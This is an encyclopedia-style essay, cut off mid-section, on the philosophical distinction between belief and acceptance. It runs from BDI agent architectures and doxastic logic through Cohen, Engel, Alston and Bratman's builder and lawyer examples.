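# Acceptance and Belief in Goal-Directed Agents and in Communication

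## Belief, intention and agents described by them

Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Acceptance, as many philosophers of mind and language use the word, is the attitude of using a proposition as a premise because doing so serves some purpose. The two usually occur together, but an agent can have one without the other. Philosophers, linguists, logicians and the computer scientists who design artificial agents have studied such cases.

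A defence lawyer is one such case. In court the lawyer takes the client's innocence as a premise and infers that somebody else with a key must have taken the money, and that the witness who remembers the client near the safe must have the wrong day. In private the lawyer thinks the client took it. Herzig and Lorini (2009) use a lawyer of this kind in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, a lecture course on the attitudes of groups, and add that the lawyer knows which view belongs to the courtroom. The lawyer's conduct need not be improper. Kaplan (1986), in *Defending Guilty People*, argued that lawyers should defend their clients vigorously whether or not they believe them innocent, partly because a defence helps a court to get the facts right.

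The lawyer's attitude to the proposition that the client is innocent isn't belief. It doesn't seem to be hope either, since nobody uses a hope to work out which witness must be mistaken.

### Attitudes and their direction of fit

Believing, hoping, wanting and intending are *propositional attitudes*, mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, so one person may fear what another hopes for and a third doubts. In the lawyer's case, the subject and the proposition are clear, but which attitude is involved is an open question.

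In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Believing something does not require thinking about it. For example, most adults believe that they have heads but rarely think about it.

Philosophers commonly sort the attitudes by *direction of fit*, a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle, among others. A belief should fit the world, so someone who believes that it is raining when it is not has a false belief and has made a mistake. A desire has the opposite direction of fit. Someone who wants rain on a dry day has made no mistake, and the desire is unsatisfied until it rains. Some philosophers go further and make truth part of what belief is. Pascal Engel holds that belief is the only propositional attitude that is correct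 exactly when its proposition is true.

The lawyer's attitude is hard to classify as either a belief or a desire. If the client turns out to be guilty, a lawyer who argued from the assumption of innocence has not made the mistake that someone who believed it would have made. But the attitude does not look like a desire either, because nothing the lawyer does in court could change whether the client took the money.

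### From beliefs and desires to plans

On a widely held view, beliefs and desires together produce intentions. If someone believes that an action would bring about a certain result, wants that result, and has no stronger desire against it, they will typically intend the action. For example, a thirsty man asked why he is walking to the fridge cites his thirst and the drink inside. Philosophers have disagreed about whether such a reason is also a cause of the walk. Many, influenced by Wittgenstein and Anscombe, denied that it is, and Donald Davidson did the most to make the causal view dominant.

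That account leaves open whether an intention is more than the belief and the desire. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), argues that it is. He starts from intentions about the future, which people could in principle do without by deciding everything at the last moment. He argues that people form them because deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

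Bratman gives the example of a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention is part of a partial plan, which leaves open how to get from the hotel to the airport. The traveller must still work this out, because a plan with no means of carrying it out is incoherent. The plan also limits the options. The traveller could take an afternoon limousine, but has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, and plans must be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. The limousine is therefore ruled out before the traveller weighs the options. Ordinary desires and beliefs about speed, convenience and cost decide only between the remaining two, a cab and a bus. Prior intentions thus act as what Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility" on options.

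None of this would work if people constantly reconsidered their plans, so Bratman adds that intentions resist reconsideration, even in the face of some new information. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and, on the way in, learns of a string quartet playing nearby. Reconsidering might favour the quartet, but it would also take time and might upset other arrangements, and the gain may not be worth it. It can then be reasonable to act on the old intention even though fresh deliberation would have overturned it. Since nobody can calculate this each time, Bratman judges whether it is reasonable by whether the person's habits of reconsidering serve their rational desires in the long run.

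### The BDI agent

Software designers adopted this picture as an architecture. A *BDI agent* is one that its designers model in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) gave one of the first logical treatments and specified when an agent may drop a goal. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, then developed a logic and working systems. In their logic, set out in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), intentions have equal standing with beliefs and goals and do not reduce to them.

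Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, justify beliefs, desires and intentions by showing why an air-traffic control system needs each. The system cannot learn the whole state of the wind from one reading, so it needs a store of information that it updates as readings arrive. This store, which may be a simple database, is its beliefs. Its desires are its many objectives, which may conflict, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and keeping the runway busy. It needs intentions because the wind can change while it is computing a landing sequence or carrying one out. Recomputing after every change would take too long, and completing the sequence regardless of changes risks disaster. The system therefore stores its current choice as an intention and reconsiders it only when something significant happens.

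The central program is a loop. On each pass it reads a queue of events, generates options, selects some of them and adds those to its intentions. It then carries out any action that is due, takes in new events, and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, OASIS, was being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data when they wrote. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several for shared tasks. The agent in charge of the landing order did not drop its schedule because of a shift in the wind alone, but kept to it until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could make its time.

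Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that an agent's store of "beliefs" need only describe the likely state of the environment. It may rest on assumptions, for example about the accuracy of a sensor, that sometimes fail in practice.

### Belief as truth in every world considered possible

Logicians who study belief mostly follow Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted both notions through possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. Having information means being able to rule out some of these worlds.

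The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the method with Zoe, who wants to feed the hens but only if there is no dog in the yard. Let p stand for "there is a hen in the yard" and q for "there is a dog in the yard". There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of truth values. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she has good hearing, the hen always clucks and the dog never barks. When she hears a cluck, she rules out the two worlds without a hen, which leaves one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She believes p because it is true in both remaining worlds. But q is true in only one of them, so she believes neither q nor its negation and does not feed the hens yet.

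In symbols, B_i p reads "agent i believes that p". Each agent has an *accessibility relation* R_i, which links a world w to every world that i considers possible when in w. The definition is then:

B_i p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that w R_i v.

Conditions on R_i correspond to principles about belief. The standard system is KD45, named after its four axioms. In the formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

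| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading | What R_i must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (B_i p ∧ B_i(p → q)) → B_i q | Whoever believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q | No condition |
| D | B_i p → ¬B_i ¬p | Nobody believes both a proposition and its negation | Some world is accessible from every world |
| 4 | B_i p → B_i B_i p | Whoever believes p believes that they believe it | If w leads to v and v leads to u, then w leads to u |
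| 5 | ¬B_i p → B_i ¬B_i p | Whoever does not believe p believes that they do not | If w leads to both v and u, then v leads to u |

Under an accompanying rule, agents believe every logical truth. The principle B_i p → p is deliberately omitted because it would make every belief true, which suits knowledge but not belief. For example, if the clucking comes from a neighbour's recording and the yard is empty, Zoe still considers only the two worlds with a hen possible, so she falsely believes there is a hen in the yard.

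Agents in KD45 can have false beliefs, but they cannot believe that any particular belief of theirs is false. This is because B_i(B_i p → p) holds for every agent i and every proposition p. If i believes p, it also believes the weaker claim "p, or I do not believe p", which is equivalent to "if I believe p, then p". If i does not believe p, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not, and so it again believes the weaker claim. Herzig and Lorini connect this theorem with Engel's idea that belief aims at truth.

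No human being believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs. In *Doxastic Logic*, Caie notes that some philosophers hold the controversial view that principles requiring this describe any possible believer. Caie prefers to treat the principles as one of several idealisations, each useful for different purposes. For engineers, the problem is the computation needed to derive all these consequences. Rao and Georgeff adopted KD45 for belief in their theory, but their working systems stored only simple facts about the present state of the world and excluded statements containing "or" or "if".

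BDI logics model goals and intentions the same way as beliefs, giving each its own set of accessible worlds. Keeping the sets separate is useful because an agent can then believe that having a tooth filled always brings pain, and intend to have the filling, without intending the pain.

### Common belief

A model with several agents can also describe what they believe together. A proposition is *common belief* in a group when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. If E p means "everyone believes p", which for two people is B_1 p ∧ B_2 p, then common belief, C p, requires E p, E E p, E E E p and so on without end. In terms of worlds, p must hold at every world reachable from the actual one in one or more steps, where each step follows either person's accessibility relation.

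*Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) describes two people sitting in a room in the evening, aware of each other, when all the lights go out. It immediately becomes common belief that the power has failed, because each notices, each sees that the other must have noticed, and so on. If it was already common belief that the clocks stop when the lights go out, it also becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped. If the two were in separate houses, both would believe that the power had failed, but neither would need to have any view about what the other had noticed.

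Higher levels of belief can affect how agents act. Herzig and Lorini describe agents who must attack together, each of whom attacks if and only if he believes that all of them will. If that rule is itself common belief, they all attack exactly when it is common belief that they all attack.

Common belief satisfies axiom 4, as individual belief does, but not axiom 5. Suppose that p is not common belief between Alice and Bob, but Alice thinks Bob wrongly believes that it is. Then Alice does not believe that Bob recognizes that p is not common belief, so this fact is not itself common belief. Stalnaker takes common belief as a first model of *common ground*, the information that the parties to a conversation treat as shared.

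### Speech acts and sincerity

Speaking is normally a public event, like the power cut. A *speech act* is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, ordering or promising. Following Paul Grice, Stalnaker holds that speakers perform these acts to achieve something and expect their hearers to recognise that intention. Both sides also recognise that the act has occurred, so even a listener who believes nothing the speaker says comes to believe that the speaker said it.

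Many speech acts also express an attitude. When Galileo asserts that the earth moves, he expresses the belief that it moves, provided he is sincere. A *sincerity condition* requires the speaker to have the attitude that the utterance expresses, such as belief for an assertion or an intention to act for a promise. A speaker who fails the condition still performs the act. A lie is still an assertion, and someone can break a promise they made in bad faith because it is still a promise.

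Hearers who assume a speaker is sincere can infer the speaker's beliefs from what they say, but the inference is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. The lawyer, by contrast, asserts something without believing it.

Suppose a designer models the lawyer as a BDI agent whose beliefs include "the client is guilty". Adding the belief "the client is innocent" would violate axiom D, which requires beliefs to be consistent. Replacing the first belief with the second would restore consistency, but the model would then describe a different lawyer, who would be astonished by a confession and might advise the client to refuse a generous plea bargain. Using a desire instead would not work either, because the lawyer cannot determine which witness to challenge just from wanting an acquittal.

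Intentions seem to fit the lawyer better, because the lawyer chose to treat the client as innocent when taking the case and can stop when it ends. Rao and Georgeff hold that an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires but can choose what to do with its intentions. However, the lawyer's reasoning in court needs a premise about who took the money, and an intention to argue for innocence doesn't provide one, because it is about what the lawyer will do.

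Rao and Georgeff claimed only that beliefs, desires and intentions are necessary for agents in domains like theirs, not that they are sufficient. Bratman himself came to doubt that belief supplies all the premises of practical reasoning, and *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (2009) suggests that other cognitive attitudes guide it too. A model in which only beliefs carry information must therefore either include another attitude that supplies premises or show how beliefs, desires and intentions can together do what the lawyer does.

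## How accepting differs from believing

Most discussions of the lawyer's attitude start from two definitions by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who is not the Cohen of Cohen and Levesque. He published them in a 1989 article and then at length in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Cohen defines believing that p as having a disposition, when thinking about the matter, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". He defines accepting that p as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". Someone with this policy uses p as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not p feels true to them. The lawyer therefore believes that the client is guilty and accepts that the client is innocent. People can also accept what they believe, and Cohen thinks that believing something is often a reason to accept it, though not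 always a sufficient one.

Two other philosophers had already given the word different meanings. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen held that scientists who accept a theory believe it to be *empirically adequate* and commit themselves to the research programme that goes with it. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, so scientists can accept it without believing what it implies about things too small to observe. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) uses the word for any way of treating a proposition as true, including believing, presupposing, postulating and assuming. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, sets this usage aside as too broad for studying what people do when they reason from something other than their beliefs.

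An example from Dellsén's *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* shows how the three meanings differ. A particle physicist cannot bring herself to believe in atoms, but she always uses the atomic theory to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. She accepts the theory in Cohen's sense, because she has a policy of reasoning from it, and in Stalnaker's, because she treats it as true. Van Fraassen's sense requires a further belief, so she does not accept the theory in that sense if she suspects that it gets some measurement wrong and uses it only for lack of a better one. Suppose that a retired colleague firmly believes in atoms but has no plans to use the theory for anything. He accepts it only in Stalnaker's sense, because he has neither a policy of reasoning from it nor a research programme.

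Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, argues that van Fraassen sets too strict a standard for accepting a theory. Scientists often accept a theory while knowing that some observations count against it, and they may accept it only for some purposes.

### Engel, Alston and Mosterín on the two attitudes

Several philosophers kept Cohen's notion of acceptance but not his account of belief. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, does not see what a feeling that p is true would be. He treats belief as a persisting disposition that may never come to mind. He distinguishes it from consciously judging that p, which is how a belief ordinarily shows itself, and from Cohen's policy of acceptance, which may involve no conscious judgement. Engel thinks Cohen did not distinguish the judgement from the policy clearly enough.

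Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, also includes the feeling in belief, but as one tendency among several. People who believe that p also tend to say yes when asked whether p, to draw conclusions from it, to act on it, and to be surprised if it turns out false. Accepting p produces nearly the same tendencies, without the feeling, so it adds nothing for someone who already firmly believes p. Cohen, by contrast, holds that only acceptance involves using p as a premise, so anyone who reasons from a belief must also accept it.

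Alston also defines acceptance more narrowly than Cohen does. For Alston, accepting a proposition means regarding it as true, whereas someone can assume it as a working hypothesis without taking a stand on whether it is true. In his example, the captain of a defending football team thinks it most likely that the opposing quarterback will send the fullback through the middle. The captain isn't sure, but he accepts that this is the play and lines up his players accordingly. By this definition, the lawyer only assumes that the client is innocent.

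Mosterín thinks that believing p and accepting p are both dispositions to behave as if p, but that they have different origins. People find themselves with beliefs, but they accept things by deciding to. He compares believing to being in love and accepting to getting married. Descartes treated judgement as an act of will, while Hume thought that belief happens to people, as love does. Mosterín thinks Descartes was right about acceptance and Hume was right about belief.

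### Truth or success

Philosophers often say that belief *aims at truth*, following Bernard Williams in *Deciding to Believe*. Williams meant by this metaphor that beliefs can be true or false, that believing p is the same as believing that p is true, and that saying "I believe that p" is a qualified way of asserting p. The Harvard teaching notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) object that the first two points also apply to supposing and imagining. Someone who supposes, for the sake of argument, that Napoleon won at Waterloo supposes something false but has made no mistake.

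The distinctive feature of belief must therefore be that a false belief is a mistake. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, explains this in terms of what other people can ask of a believer. Someone who believes that the butler did it should be able to give reasons for thinking so, while someone who only supposes it doesn't have to.

Engel holds that acceptance aims at usefulness or success rather than truth, and Mosterín's example of a toll bridge shows how this changes the test of correctness. Neither the bridge's engineer nor its financial manager knows how much traffic it will carry. The engineer plans for an unrealistically high figure so that the bridge will not collapse, and the manager plans for an unrealistically low one so that the business will not fail. One person could do both jobs and accept both figures. If the real traffic falls between the two, both figures were false,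 but accepting them was not a mistake.

Scientific explanation is a harder case, because most philosophers hold that a correct explanation needs true premises. If there were no atoms, Dellsén's physicist would have failed to explain Brownian motion, and her acceptance would have failed because what she accepted was false. But truth matters here because her purpose requires it, just as safety matters to the engineer because of the engineer's purpose.

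The best objection comes from Alston's example of a philosopher who has studied the arguments about free will. She concludes that they favour libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that this is incompatible with determinism. She still has doubts, so she does not flatly believe it, but she accepts it, defends it and draws conclusions from it. She seems to be asking only whether the view is true. But if she holds it because the arguments favour it, and would give it up on learning that it was false, she is hard to distinguish from someone who believes it hesitantly. Alston distinguishes her from such a believer by her lack of a feeling of conviction.

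### Believing and accepting at will

Williams argued that no creature could believe at will, whereas there could be creatures that blush at will, even though humans cannot. If people could acquire a belief by deciding to, they could acquire it whether or not it was true, and they would know this. Beforehand, they could not seriously think of it as a belief, since a belief is supposed to represent how things are. Afterwards, they could not both take it to be true and know that they had acquired it at will. They could therefore never recognise any of their beliefs as chosen, and Williams doubted that they could know they had the ability at all.

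The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied by inventing a community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something they already have some evidence for, and immediately forget having done so. If someone later tells a Credamite where the belief came from, he either rejects the report or loses the belief. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes wills himself to believe things, but he can never identify a current belief as one of these. The Harvard notes compare this to forgetting, since people know that they forget things but can't name anything they have currently forgotten.

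Hieronymi thinks Bennett's example defeats Williams's argument but not its conclusion, for which she offers a different argument. A reason for a belief can bear on whether the belief is true or on whether it would be good to have. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he is guilty, and anyone who finds such reasons convincing thereby believes that he is. But suppose a witness is a terrible liar and will die unless she testifies convincingly that the butler is innocent. She has a good reason to want to believe he is innocent, but finding that reason convincing only gives her the belief that it would be good to believe him innocent. She might get the belief itself by taking a pill or undergoing hypnosis, but she would then be producing it in herself, much as people can make themselves blush by doing something embarrassing.

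*Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) answers Williams by pointing to self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose an athlete will win if and only if she believes she will. She does not acquire this belief "whether it is true or not", because having it makes it true. But few beliefs are like this. The butler's innocence, for example, does not depend on what the witness thinks.

Accepting is much easier to choose than believing. Dellsén compares it to adopting a policy of exercising three times a week. The lawyer's professional duty is reason enough to take the client's innocence as a premise, even though it is not evidence of innocence. But the choice has limits. Alston says the football captain could not have accepted that the quarterback would run the wrong way, and that the philosopher in his example could not accept that human beings are unconscious automata. These limits exist partly because he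 requires anyone who accepts a proposition to regard it as true. The lawyer only has to reason from the client's innocence, and so has more freedom.

Soter adds that after deciding to accept something, a person must make an effort to keep accepting it, and may fail. For example, a father may believe that his child is lying about something serious but decide to accept what the child says. He then has to notice each time the belief is about to affect his reasoning, block it, and redirect his thinking. When he is tired or distracted, he may start reasoning from his belief again.

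Cohen grouped acceptance with intention as voluntary, and belief with desire as involuntary, but Hieronymi argues that people cannot intend at will either. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle makes this plausible. A billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who intends tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not they then drink it. The money is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink, and it is hard to form the intention without a reason to drink. A prize for having a policy of reasoning from p would create the same problem. The lawyer does not face it, because a lawyer has reasons to use the premise. So acceptance responds to practical reasons, but only to reasons for or against using the premise.

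Raimo Tuomela, a philosopher of social action, denies that the will is the main difference between accepting and believing. He argues that people can come to accept something, and go on accepting it, without intending to. A commuter may plan every morning around the 8.10 train for years without ever deciding to assume that it will run. Tuomela adds that anyone who accepts p unintentionally also believes p. If he is right, acceptance without belief is always intentional.

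### Degrees

Cohen holds that belief ranges from an inkling to certainty, whereas a person either accepts a proposition or does not. Engel illustrates this with an umbrella. He thinks it will probably rain, but clouds in his region often pass without rain. He still takes it entirely for granted as a premise that it will rain, and brings an umbrella instead of weighing the probability of rain against the nuisance of carrying one.

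There are reasons to doubt both that belief comes in degrees and that acceptance is all or nothing. Alston is inclined to think that flatly believing p excludes all doubt, and that weaker states deserve other names, such as being of the opinion that p. That would make belief all or nothing too, though he goes along with the usual view for convenience. The father in Soter's example may block his suspicion in most of his reasoning but not all of it, and it seems natural to say that he accepts the child's story to a large extent. Mosterín treats both belief and acceptance as either all or nothing or a matter of degree, depending on how one chooses to describe them.

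Engel objects that acceptance still depends on probabilities, since they help determine what is worth accepting. Cohen agrees that propositions can be more or less worthy of acceptance, but this does not make acceptance itself a matter of degree. Mosterín compares acceptance to marriage, where partners may be more or less suitable but a person is either married or not.

Some decision theorists, including Richard Jeffrey and Patrick Maher, hold that rational action needs only degrees of belief and preferences. Dellsén agrees about practical decisions. For example, someone may reasonably choose a seafood restaurant on the off chance that it serves clams, without believing or accepting that it does. Others reply that nobody could do all the calculations this would require, which would explain why people with limited time might want premises they can take for granted.

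### Contexts

In Soter's example, a lawyer accepts a client's innocence in court but not at brunch with friends. Belief does not seem to vary with context in this way. Engel points out that it would be odd to say that on Wednesdays he believes Hong Kong is a noisy town, but on Sundays he does not. He might believe that it is noisier on Wednesdays, but he would hold that belief all week.

Some philosophers think belief is *fragmented*, meaning that people store their beliefs in separate compartments and draw on different ones in different situations. If so, belief varies with context, as acceptance does. But as Soter notes, these philosophers do not appear to claim that people choose which compartment to use. The lawyer, by contrast, knows that the premise is for use in the courtroom.

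A harder case is acceptance that does not vary with context. Alston describes Christians who are not convinced of the central doctrines but have resolved to live by them. They pray, worship and make decisions on that basis, and Alston thinks that many sincere modern Christians are like this. These Christians do not set the doctrines aside in any context. Cohen's 1989 definition already allows for this, since it covers using a premise "in some or all contexts".

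### Evidence

Beliefs normally change with the evidence, without anyone deciding to change them. Acceptance can go beyond the evidence. Engel takes an example from Kant, in which a doctor must treat a patient in danger from an unknown disease. The doctor concludes from the symptoms that it is phthisis (tuberculosis) and treats it, while knowing that another doctor might judge better. Because the doctor must act, relying on the diagnosis more firmly than the symptoms alone would justify is reasonable.

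Beliefs do not always follow the evidence either. Mosterín describes someone brought up to think that 13 is unlucky, who later considers the evidence and accepts that it is a number like any other. This person still avoids rooms and tickets numbered 13, and Mosterín concludes that the old belief has survived despite the evidence. Lack of evidence is a fault in this belief, but it is not in itself a fault in the engineer's traffic figure.

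Engel argues that acceptance nevertheless rests on belief. If he believed it would stay dry, it would be strange for him to accept that it would rain and carry an umbrella through a sunny Hong Kong autumn. Schopenhauer reportedly always sat near the door in case of fire, which Engel thinks looks more like a mania than prudence. In Engel's view, even the lawyer accepts that the client is innocent because he believes the client is guilty, and without that belief he would not need to accept the client's innocence.

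This last step is unconvincing, because a lawyer with no opinion about the client's guilt would argue from the same premise for the same professional reasons. Engel's examples show that sensible accepting requires beliefs about what is at stake and what the premise is for, but not that it requires any particular belief about the premise itself.

### Language

According to Cohen, accepting a proposition requires putting it into words, though not necessarily aloud, while believing it does not. Animals and infants can therefore believe things but cannot accept them. Mosterín gives the example of catching a ball, in which the brain works out where the hand should go without explicit reasoning. Someone could in principle reason from stated premises instead, by measuring the angles and applying Newtonian mechanics, but would finish much too late to catch the ball.

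Dubucs (2000), in *Belief and Acceptance*, suspects that no single concept of belief can cover both what sincere speech expresses and what animals have, and suggests dividing the concept. Lehrer (2000), in *Acceptance and Belief Revisited*, similarly treats belief and acceptance as two levels of mentality.

People can even hold a sentence true without understanding it. Engel imagines someone reading, in a book by an expert on Taoism, that "you cannot get a shi without having a cheng". The reader knows neither word but trusts the expert. If the expert later mentions someone who has a shi, the reader could still use the sentence as a premise and infer that this person has a cheng. Mosterín says that people can accept, but cannot believe, what they do not understand, and gives the doctrine of the Trinity as an example.

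Cohen's claim that acceptance requires language is harder to defend because he also allows acceptance to be tacit. The commuter accepts that the 8.10 will run but never puts this into words. If it is enough that he could, then the requirement is only that an accepter be able to say what he accepts, and it is less clear why a creature without language could not rely on something in the same way. The argument from language is strongest for policies that people adopt deliberately and for a stated purpose.

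### Closure and the preface paradox

A set of propositions is *closed under deduction* if it includes everything that follows from its members. Cohen holds that acceptance is closed in this way, at least for consequences the accepter recognises, and that belief is not. The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, is the standard argument against closure for belief.

Suppose a historian has written a book about European emigration to North America. It makes 100 claims, and her research has made her 99 per cent confident of each. If mistakes in different claims are independent, the probability that all the claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. She should therefore be about 63 per cent confident that the book contains at least one mistake. Yet she believes each of the 100 claims, and together they entail that the book contains none.

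Many philosophers think that belief requires a probability above some threshold. If so, the problem arises long before the hundredth claim. With a threshold of 0.95, the historian may believe each claim separately. She may also believe the conjunction of any five claims, which has a probability of about 0.951, but not of any six, which has a probability of about 0.941. If the book had 299 such claims, the probability of at least one mistake would exceed 0.95. She would then be entitled to believe every claim in the book and also to believe that at least one of them is false.

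One response is to keep closure and give up the link between belief and confidence. Mark Kaplan, who is not the Kaplan who wrote about defence lawyers, says that the historian should be prepared to believe that her book has no mistakes, though she should not be confident of it. For him, people believe, roughly, what they would assert if their only aim were to assert the truth. David Christensen objects that this leads to absurd conclusions. If the historian also believes that anyone who writes a book without mistakes will soon win a large prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car, then she should be prepared to believe that she will soon be driving one.

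Acceptance avoids this problem because it does not require confidence. The historian can use all 100 claims as premises even though the probability that they are all true is only 0.37. She must also accept what follows from them, because she is using them together to explain the emigration. If a critic shows that a dozen of her claims together entail something she denies, she cannot reply that each claim is very probable and that she never meant to defend them all at once. She must either accept the conclusion or give up at least one of the claims.

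Opponents of closure answer that probability explains the force of the critic's argument just as well. Suppose that the threshold for belief is 0.9, and that the historian believes three independent claims which together entail a conclusion. The probability that the conclusion is false is then at most 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, so she cannot also believe its negation. Dellsén replies that this explanation fails with 22 premises, because the limit rises to just over 0.9. Yet denying what follows from 22 of one's claims seems no more reasonable than denying what follows from three. Dellsén also objects that the explanation shows why she may not deny the conclusion, but not why she has to endorse it.

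Dellsén nevertheless thinks that Cohen goes too far by applying closure to acceptance in every context. Cohen has to say that the historian cannot rationally admit in her preface that the book contains a mistake. Dellsén requires closure only among the premises that someone uses to explain a particular phenomenon. The historian's admission is about her book and her own fallibility. She does not use it to explain why Europeans emigrated, so it does not conflict with the claims she does use. She also does not have to accept anything about sports cars, because her beliefs about prizes are not among those premises either. Physicists likewise use quantum mechanics for some phenomena and general relativity for others, although the two theories are incompatible. They look for a single theory partly because some phenomena seem to require both.

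Cohen also claims that nobody can knowingly accept inconsistent propositions. Proof by contradiction is a possible counterexample, because a mathematician takes as a premise the negation of what she hopes to prove and reasons from it until she reaches a contradiction. Mosterín counts this as a routine case of acceptance, but Dellsén disagrees because the mathematician is only exploring the premise and has no general policy of relying on it. Dellsén also exempts storytelling and role-playing from closure, since a game of make-believe can continue even if its premises are inconsistent.

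### What makes an attitude acceptance

The best candidate for the defining difference between accepting and believing is what counts as a mistake in each. People have to defend a belief by giving reasons to think it true, but they can defend accepting a premise by explaining what they are using it for. Because a useful purpose is a reason to use a premise but not to think it true, people can choose to accept something for practical reasons but, outside special cases, cannot choose to believe it for those reasons. People can also accept a premise in only one context, because their purpose may be as narrow as a trial or as wide as a religious life.

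The remaining features usually separate acceptance from belief but do not define the difference. Acceptance is often all or nothing, deliberate, expressible in words and independent of the evidence, but each of these has exceptions or disputed cases. Closure is best understood as a rule for agents whose accepted premises have to work together, as the historian's do. Someone who breaks it may be accepting badly rather than not accepting at all. On this account, the lawyer and the bridge engineer clearly accept without believing. Alston's philosopher, who would defend free will by arguing that people really have it, is closer to a hesitant believer.

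## Acceptance in planning and acting

The lawyer and the bridge engineer reason from premises they need not believe, because their jobs call for it. Bratman argues that people do the same when they plan dinner parties and building work. He opposes the principle that people must believe whatever they take for granted when reasoning about what to do, a principle that Muñoz (2017) calls familiar in *Thinking, Acting, Considering*. Bratman writes that, on the usual view, people pursue their intentions and desires "in the light of what we believe", and he questions that phrase.

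Bratman published the argument in 1992, and it belongs with his work on planners who have limited time and information. In 1989 he had given a paper called "Context-Relative Acceptance" at an American Association for Artificial Intelligence symposium on limited rationality.

### Two premises about context

Bratman's first premise is that reasonable belief does not vary with practical context, which Engel's remark about Hong Kong on Wednesdays and Sundays also illustrates. His second is that what people reasonably take for granted when they deliberate does vary with practical context. If both are true, people sometimes reasonably take for granted things they do not believe, and something besides belief guides their deliberation, which Bratman calls acceptance in a context.

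He supports the second premise with examples, several of which Paglieri examines in detail in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*. In one, a builder must decide now whether to do a major construction project, due to start next month, all at once or in two parts. He is unsure whether he has the money to do it all at once, and the carpenter, the plumber and the other subcontractors can each give him only a range of possible costs. He takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and works out on that basis whether he can afford the whole project. But if someone offered him a bet on who could guess the actual total more closely, he would reason differently.

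Suppose the carpenter's range is $10,000 to $16,000, the plumber's is $6,000 to $10,000, the electrician's is $4,000 to $6,000, and the builder has $30,000. The top figures add up to $32,000, so he splits the project. For the bet, he would do better to guess a total near the midpoint, $26,000. If each bill had a one in ten chance of coming out near the top of its range, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a thousand.

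If taking something for granted were the same as believing it, the builder would believe the total was $32,000 while planning and about $26,000 while betting, based on the same estimates. By the first premise, those beliefs could not both be reasonable, yet he seems to be reasoning sensibly both times. It matters that the total cost is relevant to both the plan and the bet, because people often stop using a premise when it has no bearing on what they are doing, and that doesn't show that they never believed it.

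The builder also believes that the work will probably cost about $26,000, but he leaves this belief out of his planning. As Bratman says, what a person reasonably accepts can go beyond what they believe and need not include all of it. This conflicts with Stalnaker's broad sense of "accept", in which anyone who believes a proposition also accepts it.

Some epistemologists would reject the first premise. They hold that whether someone counts as believing a proposition depends on which possibilities they are considering, so the same state of mind can be belief in one context and not in another. On this view, the builder might believe the work will cost $32,000 while he plans, because he is not considering any lower total. But he is ignoring the lower totals on purpose. If his wife interrupted to ask what the work would probably cost, he would say about $26,000 and then carry on planning with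 the higher figure. One could reply that her question changes the context, but then his answer should disrupt his plan, and it doesn't.

### Five pressures to accept

Bratman sorts the practical reasons for accepting something under five headings. The builder's reason is that underestimating the bill would be worse than overestimating it. If he plans for too high a bill, he does in two stages what he could have done in one, but if he plans for too low a bill, he may run out of money with the house open to the rain. Paglieri adds the example of a walker in a rough part of a city, who treats every passer-by as a potential bag-snatcher but would not report any of them to the police without more evidence. In the builder's bet, a guess that is $2,000 too high is as bad as one that is $2,000 too low, so he has no reason to lean either way.

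Another reason to accept something is that it simplifies reasoning. A driver working out when to leave may treat the whole road as flat and empty. According to Paglieri, Bratman concedes that cases like this don't settle whether acceptance differs from belief. The driver, for instance, may simply believe that the rough answer will be close enough.

Cooperation is a third reason to accept something one may not believe. Two friends planning a holiday may disagree about whether a mountain pass will be open in May. They need a shared premise to make a joint plan, so they can both accept that the pass will be closed and book a hotel on the near side, even if they still disagree.

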